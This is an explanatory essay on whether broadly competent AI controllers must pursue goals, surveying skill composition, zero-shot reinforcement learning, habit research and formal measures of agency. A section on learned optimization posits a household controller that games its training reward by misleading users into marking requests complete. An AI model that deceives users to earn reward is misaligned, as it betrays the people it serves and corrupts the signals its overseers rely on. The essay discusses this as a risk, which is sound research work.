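The proof requires all tasks to have the same states, actions and goals, and to differ only in the rewards at the goals. Every action must also have a deterministic outcome. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that, under these conditions, every entry in a row of the table is one of two numbers, depending on whether the room is wanted. For the top-right room they are 1.4 and −0.7. An agent therefore needs to learn only two sets of values, one with every goal wanted and one with none, however many goals there are. For any other task, it can look up the right number for each goal. In the paper's experiments, learning more base tasks did not improve final performance.

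A task of this kind is therefore a set of goals. Four base tasks can be combined into 65,536 tasks, one for each subset of 16 goals, and the agent learns to reach all 16 before it composes anything. Composition saves it from learning each subset separately, but doesn't enable it to reach a new goal.

Choosing actions by combining the values of separate goals can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose one action leads to goal A 90% of the time and otherwise to a dead end, a second does the same for goal B, and a third leads to A or B with equal probability. If either goal will do, the third action always succeeds. But it reaches each goal only half the time, so an agent that combines the goals' separate values will choose one of the other two actions. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in the worst case, every set of wanted goals has a different best action, which means 65,535 different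 best actions for 16 goals.

The loss in performance is often small in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that when they relaxed their assumptions, their composed policies were still optimal or very close to it. In a 16-room test by Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, composed policies stayed close to the best possible return when the agent rarely slipped, and fell further below it as slips became more common.

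Logic can also specify the order in which tasks are done. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe Skill Machines, a later system that can be told, for example, to deliver coffee to an office before picking up the mail. It builds a logical combination of skills for each stage and runs the stages in sequence.

### Policies for rewards that arrive after training

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent trains without any task and must then immediately produce a good policy for a new reward. Forward-backward representations are one of the main ways to do this. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to a simulated human body.

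The value of an action depends on which states the agent will visit afterwards and on the reward in each. The method predicts these visits using two learned lists of numbers. The forward list F(s, a, z) describes where the agent is heading if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. The backward list B(s′) describes a state s′ that it might reach. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results gives the predicted visits to s′, relative to how common that state was in training.

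When someone supplies a reward r, the agent computes

z = average of r(s) × B(s)

over a sample of states s. The value of an action is then F(s, a, z) · z, and the policy takes the action for which this is highest. The formula works because F doesn't depend on which future state is in question, so the sum over future states involves only the rewards and B, and that sum is z.

Suppose the sample has two states. The first has a reward of 1 and B = (1, 0), and the second has a reward of 0.5 and B = (0, 1). Then z is (0.5, 0.25). If F is (2, 1) for stepping left and (1, 4) for stepping right, the values are 1.25 and 1.5, so the agent steps right. To reach a particular state g, it can use z = B(g).

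*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes methods that search for suitable behavior after they receive the reward from those that do so during training. Generalized policy improvement compares its stored policies once it is given a task, while a forward-backward agent has already learned a policy for each task vector z.

The method could find the best policy for any reward if the lists were unlimited in length and it had experience of every state. Training with shorter lists tends to produce only a few distinct policies, which often do badly on useful tasks. Tirinzoni and colleagues addressed this by also rewarding the agent for moving like the people in 8,902 motion-capture recordings (about 29 hours), which contained no rewards or task labels.

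They tested the resulting agent, Meta Motivo, on 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 recorded motions that it had not seen. The specialists in the table learned each reward, pose or motion separately.

| Test | Meta Motivo | Larger version | Specialists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average return on the 45 rewards | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Target poses reached | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| New motions followed | 83% | 84% | 94% |

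On the 45 rewards, Meta Motivo achieved 61% of the specialists' performance, and the larger version achieved 72%. Computing z and running the policy for an episode took 12 seconds. A planner that used a perfect model of the body scored about 18% higher but took at least 30 minutes. Human raters judged that Meta Motivo and the specialists carried out the rewarded behaviors about equally often, and found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of comparisons. Meta Motivo did poorly on movements unlike those in the recordings, such as moving along the ground. It also can't handle objects or navigate, because it senses only its own body.

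*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach on a real humanoid robot, the 29-joint Unitree G1. A single policy, trained in simulation, could follow dances, take up target poses and perform tasks defined by rewards for speed, direction or wrist height. When the researchers added a reward for walking backwards to one for raising its arms, the robot did both at once. This is possible because, under the formula for z, the z for a sum of two rewards is the sum of their z's.

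Making the policy robust enough for a real robot reduced its performance most clearly on tasks specified by rewards. In simulation, the version for the real robot scored about 26% lower on these tasks than an idealized version with full information and no variation in the body or its surroundings. Some tasks also needed a little extra adjustment. With an extra 4 kilograms on its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds, but it balanced for more than 15 seconds after a search for a better z, which left the network unchanged.

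### The task as an input

Successor features need weights, the Boolean algebra needs a formula, and a forward-backward agent needs a reward. Without these inputs, the stored skills give no basis for choosing one action over another. For example, if cans and bottles both have a weight of zero, every direction at the junction has a value of zero under both policies, so the rule doesn't determine which direction to take.

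The stored values don't rank one task above another, so the library has no overall goal of its own. Combining skills, however, requires a goal as input, as we would expect from the relocation argument.

The humanoids do have some preferences that apply to every task. Meta Motivo learned to move like the people in its recordings, and Li and colleagues also penalized movements that could damage the robot, such as pushing a joint to its limit. These preferences affect how a humanoid walks backwards, but don't give it a reason to do so.

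Someone also has to express the goal in a form the agent can use. Zero-shot methods usually assume a set of states already labeled with rewards, which is easy to produce when a formula can compute the reward, as with walking speed. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) considers a user who can only react to what the agent does. The agent then has to find out what the user likes, which it can do by trying its existing policies. It chooses among them by weighing how much each one already seems to please the user against how much the agent could still learn by trying it.

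## Controllers that pursue goals and controllers that do not

The methods for combining skills need someone to supply a goal. A controller can also run skills without a goal, and an observer may not notice the difference. For example, a timer that starts the dishwasher at noon seems to be pursuing a goal if the dishwasher is always full by then. To find out whether a controller is pursuing a goal, an observer has to change the conditions, for instance by leaving the dishwasher empty, and watch what the controller does.

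### Three controllers in the four rooms

Three controllers could run the hallway options in the grid of four rooms. A lookup table has one entry for each situation, such as "in the top-left room, go to the top hallway". A value-based controller picks the option with the highest value learned through Q-learning. A planner has a model of where each option ends, how long it takes and the reward there, and uses it to recalculate the values before every choice.

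Suppose the top hallway has a reward of 1 and the left hallway a reward of 0.5, and the agent always starts in the top-left room, five steps from each. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no slipping, the top hallway is worth 0.59 and the left one 0.30. The planner calculates these values, the value-based controller has learned them, and anyone who knows them can write the right entry in the table. As long as the building stays the same, all three controllers send the agent to the top hallway every time.

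Psychologists have the same difficulty with rats, and one of their solutions is outcome devaluation. They let a rat eat its fill of the food at the end of a path, which makes the food less appealing, and then see whether the rat still takes the path. In the grid, the equivalent is to cut the reward in the top hallway to 0. Once the planner has the new reward, it sends the agent left on the next trip. The value-based controller still has a stored value of 0.59, which falls by a tenth after each unrewarded trip because α = 0.1. The value is 0.31 after six trips and 0.28 after seven, so the agent turns left on the eighth, while the table keeps sending it to the top hallway indefinitely.

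Suppose the only reward is in the right-hand hallway, which the agent reaches through the top hallway and the top-right room. If a wall is then built between that room and the top hallway, the planner needs to correct one fact in its model, and its next calculation sends the agent through the left and bottom hallways. The value-based controller must learn that the option beyond the top hallway now fails, and then that the top hallway is no longer worth visiting. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) explains that a local correction to a model can change values everywhere, while a system with stored values has to relearn them through experience.

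If the reward moves to another hallway, the planner again adjusts as soon as it has the new location. A table can do the same if the goal is one of its inputs. With four rooms and four hallways, sixteen entries would cover every combination. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum of Habitual to Controlled Processing* describes a brain model with a component that likewise receives the current goal but makes no predictions. The component learned slowly but matched plans to goals more often than chance, and the paper classifies its behavior as goal-directed. The sixteen-entry table would still fail if a wall blocked its usual route.

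Successor features have a similar weakness. Changing the reward weights updates the values immediately, but the predicted feature totals still come from experience in the old building.

| Controller | Reward loses its worth | Route blocked | Goal moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of situations | Never adapts | Never adapts | Never adapts |
| Table of situations and goals | Never adapts | Never adapts | Adapts at once to any listed goal |
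| Learned values | Adapts after repeated trips | Adapts after repeated trips | Adapts after repeated trips |
| Successor features | Adapts at once | Adapts after relearning | Adapts at once if its features and policies cover the new goal |
| Planner with a model | Adapts at once | Adapts at once | Adapts at once |

"At once" assumes that the controller has the new information. A planner with an outdated model hits the wall just as the table does, so a fair test has to give the controller that information or let it detect the change. The result also depends on how long the test lasts. The value-based controller adapts to all three changes within a hundred trips but to none of them in a single trip.

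Some controllers plan only a few steps ahead. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people do this and rely on stored values for whatever lies beyond. In a task with three steps, people's choices reflected planning for the second step and stored values for the third. Under time pressure, they used stored values for both. In the four rooms, a controller like this might respond immediately to a nearby wall but need several trips to take account of a wall two rooms away.

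### A definition based on adaptation

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) formally define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will choose left. The mouse should also switch if the ice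 changes so that it slips 75% of the time.

Many things change their behavior in response to their surroundings without aiming at anything, so Kenton and colleagues also cut causal links. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to the location of the cheese, and a system that still responds is doing so for another reason. If the cheese arrives regardless of the mouse's position, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

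By this definition, a fixed lookup table is not an agent, even if an optimizer produced it, because its entries would stay the same if the hallways led somewhere else. The table and the optimizer together are an agent, since the optimizer would have produced different entries for a different building. Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat the same way. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will not adapt, but designers who knew of the change would have built the thermostat differently. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning are also fixed once training ends, so the agent is generally the training process rather than the finished policy.

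The answer also depends on how finely one divides a system. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies two agents in this design, an actor whose objective is a high estimate and a critic whose objective is an accurate one. The same system is a single agent trying to obtain reward when it is described more coarsely. A system can therefore have an objective that none of its parts has separately, which complicates any attempt to locate the goal in one component.

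When a controller adapts well to many changes, we can infer something about what it has learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, simulated a doctor who adjusts treatments when the population changes, for example after one disease is cured. From these adjustments alone, they could work out how the diseases caused one another, with high accuracy even when the doctor sometimes chose the worse treatment.

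### A measure based on prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is high if assuming that a system pursues a goal makes its behavior much easier to predict. For a policy π and a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome, it is

MEG = max E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))]

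The sum is over the system's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each one, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The policy π_β is the behavior to expect from something that pursues U with competence β. At β = 0, the policy is random, and as β rises, it picks the better actions more often. The maximum is over β, so the measure uses the competence level that best predicts the system's behavior.

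In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 with the cheese and −1 without it. For a single decision, the predicted probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × utility). The best prediction comes from β = log 2, which gives odds of 2 to 0.5, or 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting each action with 50% probability gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

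This measure gives a fixed lookup table the same score as the planner whose choices it copies. On a route that requires choosing between two hallways twice, with only one best choice each time, both score 1.39. The score depends only on the policy in the present environment, not on the process that produces the choices. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo also leave out how a system came about, but they ask whether its internal states can serve as beliefs about its surroundings.

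Changing the environment would distinguish the planner from the table. If the reward moves from the top hallway to the left one, the planner goes left and scores 0.69 for the new goal. The table is now wrong every time but also scores 0.69, because a policy that reliably avoids a goal is as predictable as one that reliably reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an optional change that makes the score negative when performance is worse than random, which would give the table −0.69. They leave measurement across changed environments to future work.

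The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function may cover. If it covers the system's own actions, every policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, and the measure is useless. The choice also matters for controllers that take requests. Suppose a driverless taxi's passengers ask for the airport and the station equally often. If the utility function covers only the destination, the taxi scores 0, because no fixed preference between the two places predicts its trips better than a coin toss. If the function can also depend on the request, the taxi scores 0.69.

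Loose goals are harder to detect than precise ones. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents on a grid with a cliff and widened the target area from one square to four. Even the best policies then scored lower for the goal of reaching that area, because more policies could reach it by accident. When the researchers instead searched for the utility function that best explained the behavior, the score stayed high. The agents headed for the nearest target squares, which fits a narrower goal than the one they had. A unifying objective as broad as "do something useful" might therefore be hard to find in behavior, even if a system had one.

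### Robots with fixed priorities

Some engineers deliberately built controllers without goals. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), until the mid-1980s most researchers thought a mobile robot needed one system to turn sensor data into a model of the world, another to plan and a third to carry out the plan. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985) instead proposed a stack of simple behaviors that all ran at the same time. No central program chose between them or combined the sensor readings into one map.

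Brooks fixed in advance how conflicts between the behaviors would be resolved. A higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one, but the lower layer keeps running and takes effect again when the suppression stops. Designers can therefore build and test one layer before adding the next, and a failure in a higher layer need not stop the robot. Brooks demonstrated the design in a detailed simulation. By the time of the journal version, *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), the design had controlled a real robot wandering around a laboratory.

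The first of these robots, Allen, had sonar and could track its own movement, according to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*. Its lowest layer kept it away from fixed and moving obstacles, and a second layer made it wander. Robotika.sk's *Robotic holidays 4.0/Allen* explains that a third layer looked for distant places and steered Allen toward them, overriding the direction chosen by the wandering layer. The lowest layer kept running on the way, so it could still steer Allen around a person who stepped in front of it.

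Allen turned because its sonar detected something close. It made no prediction of where turning would lead, so this behavior does not pass the blocked-route test. If someone swapped the motor connections so that a command to turn left turned the robot right, Allen's avoidance layer would steer it into obstacles, and its rules would stay the same. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, Allen is in the same position as the thermostat, because its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the swap, but the robot itself doesn't adapt.

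Allen could move safely through a place nobody had mapped for it, which was difficult for robots that had to build a model first. In a 1991 essay, *Intelligence without representation*, Brooks argued that a robot can use the world as its own model by sensing it again whenever it needs to. But Allen could do only what its builders had wired into it, so they would have had to add a new layer before it could fetch something from the next room on request.

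Brooks intended such robots to do more than wander. He listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects to building maps, then making plans to change the world and revising them. He also required the design to handle multiple goals. Allen is evidence that a robot can move safely and in varied ways without a controller that has goals, but it lacked the abilities in the upper half of the list.

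### Habits and slips of action

People also act without consulting their goals. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who walks to the usual entrance of an office building despite knowing that entrance has recently closed for renovation, then notices the mistake and heads for another door. In most modern accounts, including Wood and Rünger's (2016), familiar surroundings trigger a habit directly. Walking across campus was enough to trigger the usual route, and the professor began to pursue the goal consciously only at the closed entrance.

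Psychologists call such mistakes slips of action. Kool and colleagues give the example of someone who has promised to buy toilet paper on the way home from work but takes the usual route, which doesn't pass a shop. Unlike a planner that errs because its model is outdated, this person has the information needed to do better.

Devaluation experiments show that practice affects how easily behavior adapts. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* reports that moderately trained rats adapt with little difficulty when a reward loses its appeal, while rats with much more training keep following the same path. People show the same insensitivity after heavy practice. Both groups of rats may behave the same way before the reward changes.

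Researchers disagree about what a habit is. In one account, a cue simply triggers a response, as in the lookup table. Many computational models instead treat habits as stored values that rise or fall with experience, like those of the value-based controller. In both accounts, a habit does not depend on predicting what will happen this time.

### When habit chooses the goal

In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, Cushman and Morris (2015) proposed that people make some decisions by selecting a goal out of habit and then planning how to achieve it. This reverses the arrangement in the kitchen robot SayCan, which has deliberate choice at the top and ready-made routines underneath.

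There are too many possible goals for a person to evaluate them all. Kool and colleagues give the example of considering absconding with an aardvark, then with an abacus, and so on through the alphabet. It is quicker to choose a goal that has been rewarding in similar situations. For an experienced journalist, "obtain interviews" was a worthwhile goal yesterday and probably will be today. Getting the interviews still takes planning, because reaching a president requires different steps from reaching a political dissident.

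Cushman and Morris tested the model with a game. On each trial, participants chose between two actions from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue screen, and the other two to a red one, so a participant who picked action 1 was presumably aiming for blue. But every action also had the same small chance of leading to a green screen, where the participant might win a reward.

If someone picks action 1, lands on green by chance and wins, the win gives no reason to prefer any of the four actions next time, because all are equally likely to lead to green. The predicted next choice therefore depends on which mechanism the person is using.

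| Mechanism | Action 1 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning alone | No change | No change |
| Habit of repeating a rewarded action | More likely | No change |
| Habit of repeating a rewarded goal | More likely | More likely |

Across several experiments, participants became more likely to choose action 3 after such a win. They credited the reward to the goal of reaching blue, although they never got there, and then chose a different action that served the same goal. This is good evidence that habit can influence which goal people choose, but it doesn't show that people choose most of their goals by habit in daily life, where they may have more time to reflect and more at stake.

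A controller built this way would give different results on different tests. If an editor closes one office entrance, the journalist will plan another way in. If interviews stop being useful, perhaps because the journalist has moved to a desk job, the habit may still put "obtain interviews" first, and the journalist will still plan them well. The journalist's behavior is goal-directed in reaching each goal, but habit selects the goals. Selecting goals by their past rewards could still give the learning process one overall objective.

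### Planned sequences that look like habits

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, place goal-directed planning above habits. They describe a habit as a sequence of actions that has become a single unit, which a goal-directed system decides when to run. For example, someone who wants to eat at a restaurant across the road chooses "cross the road", then walks to the crossing, looks left and crosses without deciding on each step. The goal-directed system takes over again only after the sequence ends, for instance to choose from the menu.

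One study reexamined a type of experiment that had seemed to show people relying on stored values. Fifteen participants each completed 270 trials, with two key presses per trial. Each key brought up its usual slot machine 70% of the time and the other machine 30%. A second press on the machine then won money with a probability that switched between 0.7 and 0.2 from time to time.

After a win on an unexpected machine, a planner should switch to the key that usually brings up that machine. People often repeated their first key press instead, which looks like habit. Dezfouli and Balleine pointed out that a planner could also produce this result by treating two presses, such as left then right, as one unit. If that unit won last time, the planner would repeat it regardless of which machine had appeared.

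The two explanations predict different second presses. If people are running a sequence, they should repeat the second press too, even when a different machine comes up. Dezfouli and Balleine found that after a win, participants who repeated their first press were also more likely to repeat the second on a different machine. Simulations with separate habits at each stage did not reproduce this pattern. Models in which planning selects sequences also fit the data better overall, although the researchers say their results do not exclude every explanation based on stored values.

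In options terminology, such a sequence is a skill that runs to completion regardless of what happens along the way. If all habits worked like this, apparent habits would often come from a goal-directed controller, as one would expect from the relocation argument.

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, tested whether action sequences could explain all the behavior that looks like reliance on stored values. In the older game, every trial ended in a win or no win, so a planner could learn that a sequence had won without registering which machine had paid. They replaced these two outcomes with payoffs from −5 to 5. Treating each amount as a separate outcome would have meant tracking 44 probabilities, so it was more natural to remember how much each choice on each machine paid. A planner that runs sequences would then credit the right machine, and its behavior would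 no longer look like reliance on stored values.

In two experiments, people showed signs of both planning with sequences and repeating single actions because of past rewards. Sequences therefore account for some apparent habits but not all. They also don't easily explain Cushman and Morris's earlier result, since repeating a sequence that begins with action 1 would not make anyone choose action 3.

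### When a controller can do without goals

A controller without goals works best in familiar situations, because a good response to each one must already have been found. Allen's designers worked out its responses in advance, while a commuter learns them through practice. If situations vary, a table of responses soon becomes impractical. When the right skill depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, the table may need 1,048,576 entries, and each additional fact, such as whether a door is locked, doubles that number.

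A fixed ranking of skills also requires that few of them conflict. Three behaviors make only three pairs to rank, but a kitchen robot with twelve skills has 66 pairs, and a library of 100 skills has 4,950. The ranking must also be right on every occasion. "Avoid obstacles before exploring" nearly always is, but whether the robot should finish washing up or answer the door depends on who is at the door.

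The cues must also be reliable. The professor's campus looked the same after the entrance closed, so the familiar cue led to the wrong door. Voyager could find its programs by similar wording partly because GPT-4 then chose which ones to use.

Even when these conditions hold only roughly, planning may not be worth the effort. In experiments by Kool and colleagues, people planned more when the researchers multiplied the rewards by five, but only in a game where planning raised their earnings. Held et al. (2025) list mental load, time and stress among the other influences on how much people plan. Kool and colleagues suggest that people use past rewards and effort to learn when planning is worthwhile. Calculating the benefit of planning each time would use up much of the effort that habits save.

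A system can also act out of habit and plan only when a habit fails, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes. The Programmatic Skill Network does much the same in Minecraft. This works if failures are easy to notice. A closed door immediately stops someone walking out of habit, but an agent that keeps visiting an empty hallway meets no obstacle, so it needs a record of what it should have found there.

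## The argument that the controller must be goal-directed

A broadly competent agent often has to act in conditions where a controller without goals does badly. The relocation argument concludes from this that the agent's controller must pursue a goal, in five steps:

1. A broad agent can do tasks for which nobody stored the right combination of skills.
2. The possible combinations are too numerous to store in advance.
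3. The controller must therefore choose skills by their expected outcomes.
4. Choosing by expected outcomes is goal-directed.
5. One objective therefore governs everything the system does.

The starting point is a matter of definition, since breadth as used here includes such tasks. Trouble can begin with the count of combinations.

### How many combinations there are

A library of 50 skills allows 50⁶ sequences of six skills, or about 15.6 billion. Trying them all at one per second would take 495 years. For sequences of ten skills, the number rises to about 98 quadrillion.

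A list of sequences is useless until someone has worked out which one suits which request in which situation, and that would take centuries. Storing the list would be easy. Each skill in a sequence takes up six bits, so all 15.6 billion sequences would fit into about 70 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold.

The count also includes many sequences that make no sense, such as putting down a sponge before picking one up. If only five of the 50 skills make sense after any given skill, the number of six-skill sequences falls to 50 × 5⁵, or 156,250. A company could test that many in a simulator and store the best sequence for each common request. But there would still be about 98 million ten-skill sequences, and a sequence that works in one kitchen may fail in another where the cups are in a different cupboard. So there are too many combinations to store for long tasks in varied surroundings,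 but a machine with a few dozen strictly ordered skills could use a stored table.

### Choosing without searching

Even where a table is impossible, a controller may not need to compare outcomes. A child who has learned long division can divide numbers that nobody has divided before. A trained network might likewise produce the right skill from a task description in a single pass, even if that description never came up in training.

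Drexler describes a small-scale example in translation software. Some networks have many specialized parts and a gate that activates only those relevant to the current input. This can make the network 100 to 1,000 times larger with little extra computation. The gate is a controller of sorts, and it selects from a large pool without predicting the result of each choice. The humanoid Meta Motivo works similarly, because its training produced a policy for each task vector before anyone set a task.

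Shah (2019) argues in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that a programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without rating their consequences, and that such an algorithm could be highly intelligent. Shah still expects very advanced systems to be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. This prediction about what people will build doesn't settle whether they could build something else.

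A single-pass controller might also behave like a planner. If its training included closed doors, it may turn toward another door as soon as it sees one closed. A controller can respond to expected outcomes by searching when it chooses, but a network can also learn those responses beforehand, so a controller that doesn't search may still be goal-directed.

### What a competent controller has to know

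*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whether or not its designers built one in. This makes it less plausible that a broadly competent controller could ignore consequences altogether.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other and sees the whole state, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes in a given state never change. The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and always takes the same action given the same goal and history. A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then the pantry, or a choice between several such series. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals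 in the longest series.

For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let P be the probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. From the agent's policy alone, an observer can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is limited by

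|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an action that works half the time, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.024 at a depth of 1,001. Even for an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.071 at a depth of 1,001. An agent that often fails at long tasks must therefore still contain a lot of information about how its environment works.

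#### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof depends on either-or goals. Suppose a push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to learn this number from the agent. The researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can step left first and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or step right first and then have the door open more than k times in 100 pushes.

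A competent agent steps left if k is 90, because the first outcome is then almost certain, and steps right if k is 50. As the researcher raises k from one question to the next, the agent's answer switches at about 70, which reveals the probability before the agent has pushed anything. An agent with a higher failure rate may answer wrongly when the two outcomes are about equally likely, so the estimate has a margin of error.

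Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A second theorem limits this result by showing that an agent can be perfect at every goal it must achieve with its next action, even if we can learn nothing about the probabilities from its policy. If we treat each skill as one action, a controller needs a model when it has to arrange six skills in a row for many different purposes, but not when it only ever has to pick one skill for an immediate result.

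*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and agents that choose partly at random. The partly random agents must reach more than half of the best possible success rate, and the resulting estimate is less precise. Agents that meet this condition therefore can't avoid learning about their environment by acting unpredictably. The paper also shows that an agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

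### A model of the world without a goal

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous lookup table with a correct entry for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions. An observer could extract a model from the table by asking the same questions, even though using the table involves no prediction and a robot following it would run into a newly built wall.

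The theorem permits this because it assumes an environment that never changes. Richens and colleagues compare the theorem with the earlier result about a doctor who adjusts treatments to a changing population, and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

The model may also have gaps. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose, and that researchers use the term for anything from next-state predictors to video generators. Richens and colleagues' error limit allows similar gaps, because an agent with limited depth may never have learned that one push in ten thousand breaks the handle.

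Most importantly, this kind of agent receives its goal as an input. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues infer the model from a policy and the goals given to it. Their procedure cannot reveal what an agent wants, because the person querying the agent supplies every goal. The recovered model can be used to pursue different goals, but it gives the agent no reason to pursue any of them.

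### Why training might produce a search

The theorem doesn't determine how a controller uses what it knows. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training would produce a network that itself searches for good actions. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible actions or plans and scores them against an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because its designer did the searching for a shape that would keep water in the bottle.

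Their argument concerns where the work of finding a good action takes place. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the number of options still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them on preparing a response to each situation. Or it can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of searching in whatever situation it meets. The amount of work that benefits each situation is then

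(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide its preparation among all N situations, but the network can apply its full search to each one. Suppose P is 1,000 and building x bits of search uses 5x² of it. With 10 situations, the best choice is x = 1, which gives 99.5 bits of preparation for each situation and 1 bit of search. With 100 situations, the best choice is x = 10, which gives 5 bits of preparation for each situation and 10 bits of search. The more varied the environment, the more useful it is for the network to work out its response when a situation arises.

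A skill library changes this calculation, because the formula assumes that situations have nothing in common. If a hundred household tasks all involve opening doors, the system can learn that skill once and reuse it in every task. Sharing skills therefore reduces the pressure toward search within each skill. The choice and order of skills still vary from task to task, so the remaining pressure falls mostly on the controller, much as in the relocation argument. Hubinger and colleagues themselves suggest that building many separate AI services, each with a narrow range of tasks, might make learned search less likely.

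Other pressures work against learned search. Limiting computing time when the system acts favors responses prepared in advance. Training also proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until it is mostly complete. Hubinger and colleagues describe their formula as a toy model, and in 2019 they expected learned search mainly in future systems. In 2025, Richens and colleagues cited studies suggesting that some agents trained without an explicit model had learned one anyway and had begun to plan.

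#### What training rewards and what the controller pursues

A learned search can have a different objective from the one that training rewarded. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, in mazes where every door happens to be red. It would earn the same reward whether it learned to head for doors or for red things. Only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would reveal the difference.

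Suppose developers train a household controller on thousands of requests and reward it whenever a user marks one as completed. Although this is the only reward used in training, the finished controller could work in several ways. It might try to get requests marked as completed, including by misleading users. It might try to complete its current request, whatever that is. Or it might follow learned rules that worked in training, without aiming at anything. All three controllers could earn the same reward until circumstances change.

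Whether a system was trained with one reward is therefore a separate question from whether it pursues one goal. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as a loose analogy. Selection favored genes that made more copies of themselves, yet people pursue other goals, and some decide not to have children.

### From a goal in every task to one goal for all tasks

Choosing by expected outcomes is goal-directed by the definition used here, but how far ahead the goals extend can vary greatly. SayCan looks ahead one skill at a time. Shah imagines a planner that learns to produce plans for the next hour, paired with a second system that carries them out and leaves instructions for whoever takes over. Both would be goal-directed, but neither would have goals about what happens next year.

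None of this implies that one objective governs the whole system. A controller can have a goal in every task without having the same goal in all of them. The driverless taxi, for example, pursues each destination only until it arrives, then pursues the next.

Richens and colleagues' agents are an even clearer case. When someone replaces the goal, the rule that picks the next action no longer depends on the old one at all. The same agent also has to be good at getting the door to open at most 70 times and at getting it to open more than 70 times, although achieving one rules out the other. A broader agent is competent at more goals that conflict in this way, which makes it harder to treat any one of them as the goal of the whole system.

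A defender of the argument could answer that the agent does have one goal, to do whatever the current task requires. Shah accepts that one could describe an obedient assistant this way, as a system that optimizes for following orders without doing anything people would reliably judge to be crazy. Shah prefers not to, because the description suggests a machine that maximizes a function in which a small mistake could be disastrous.

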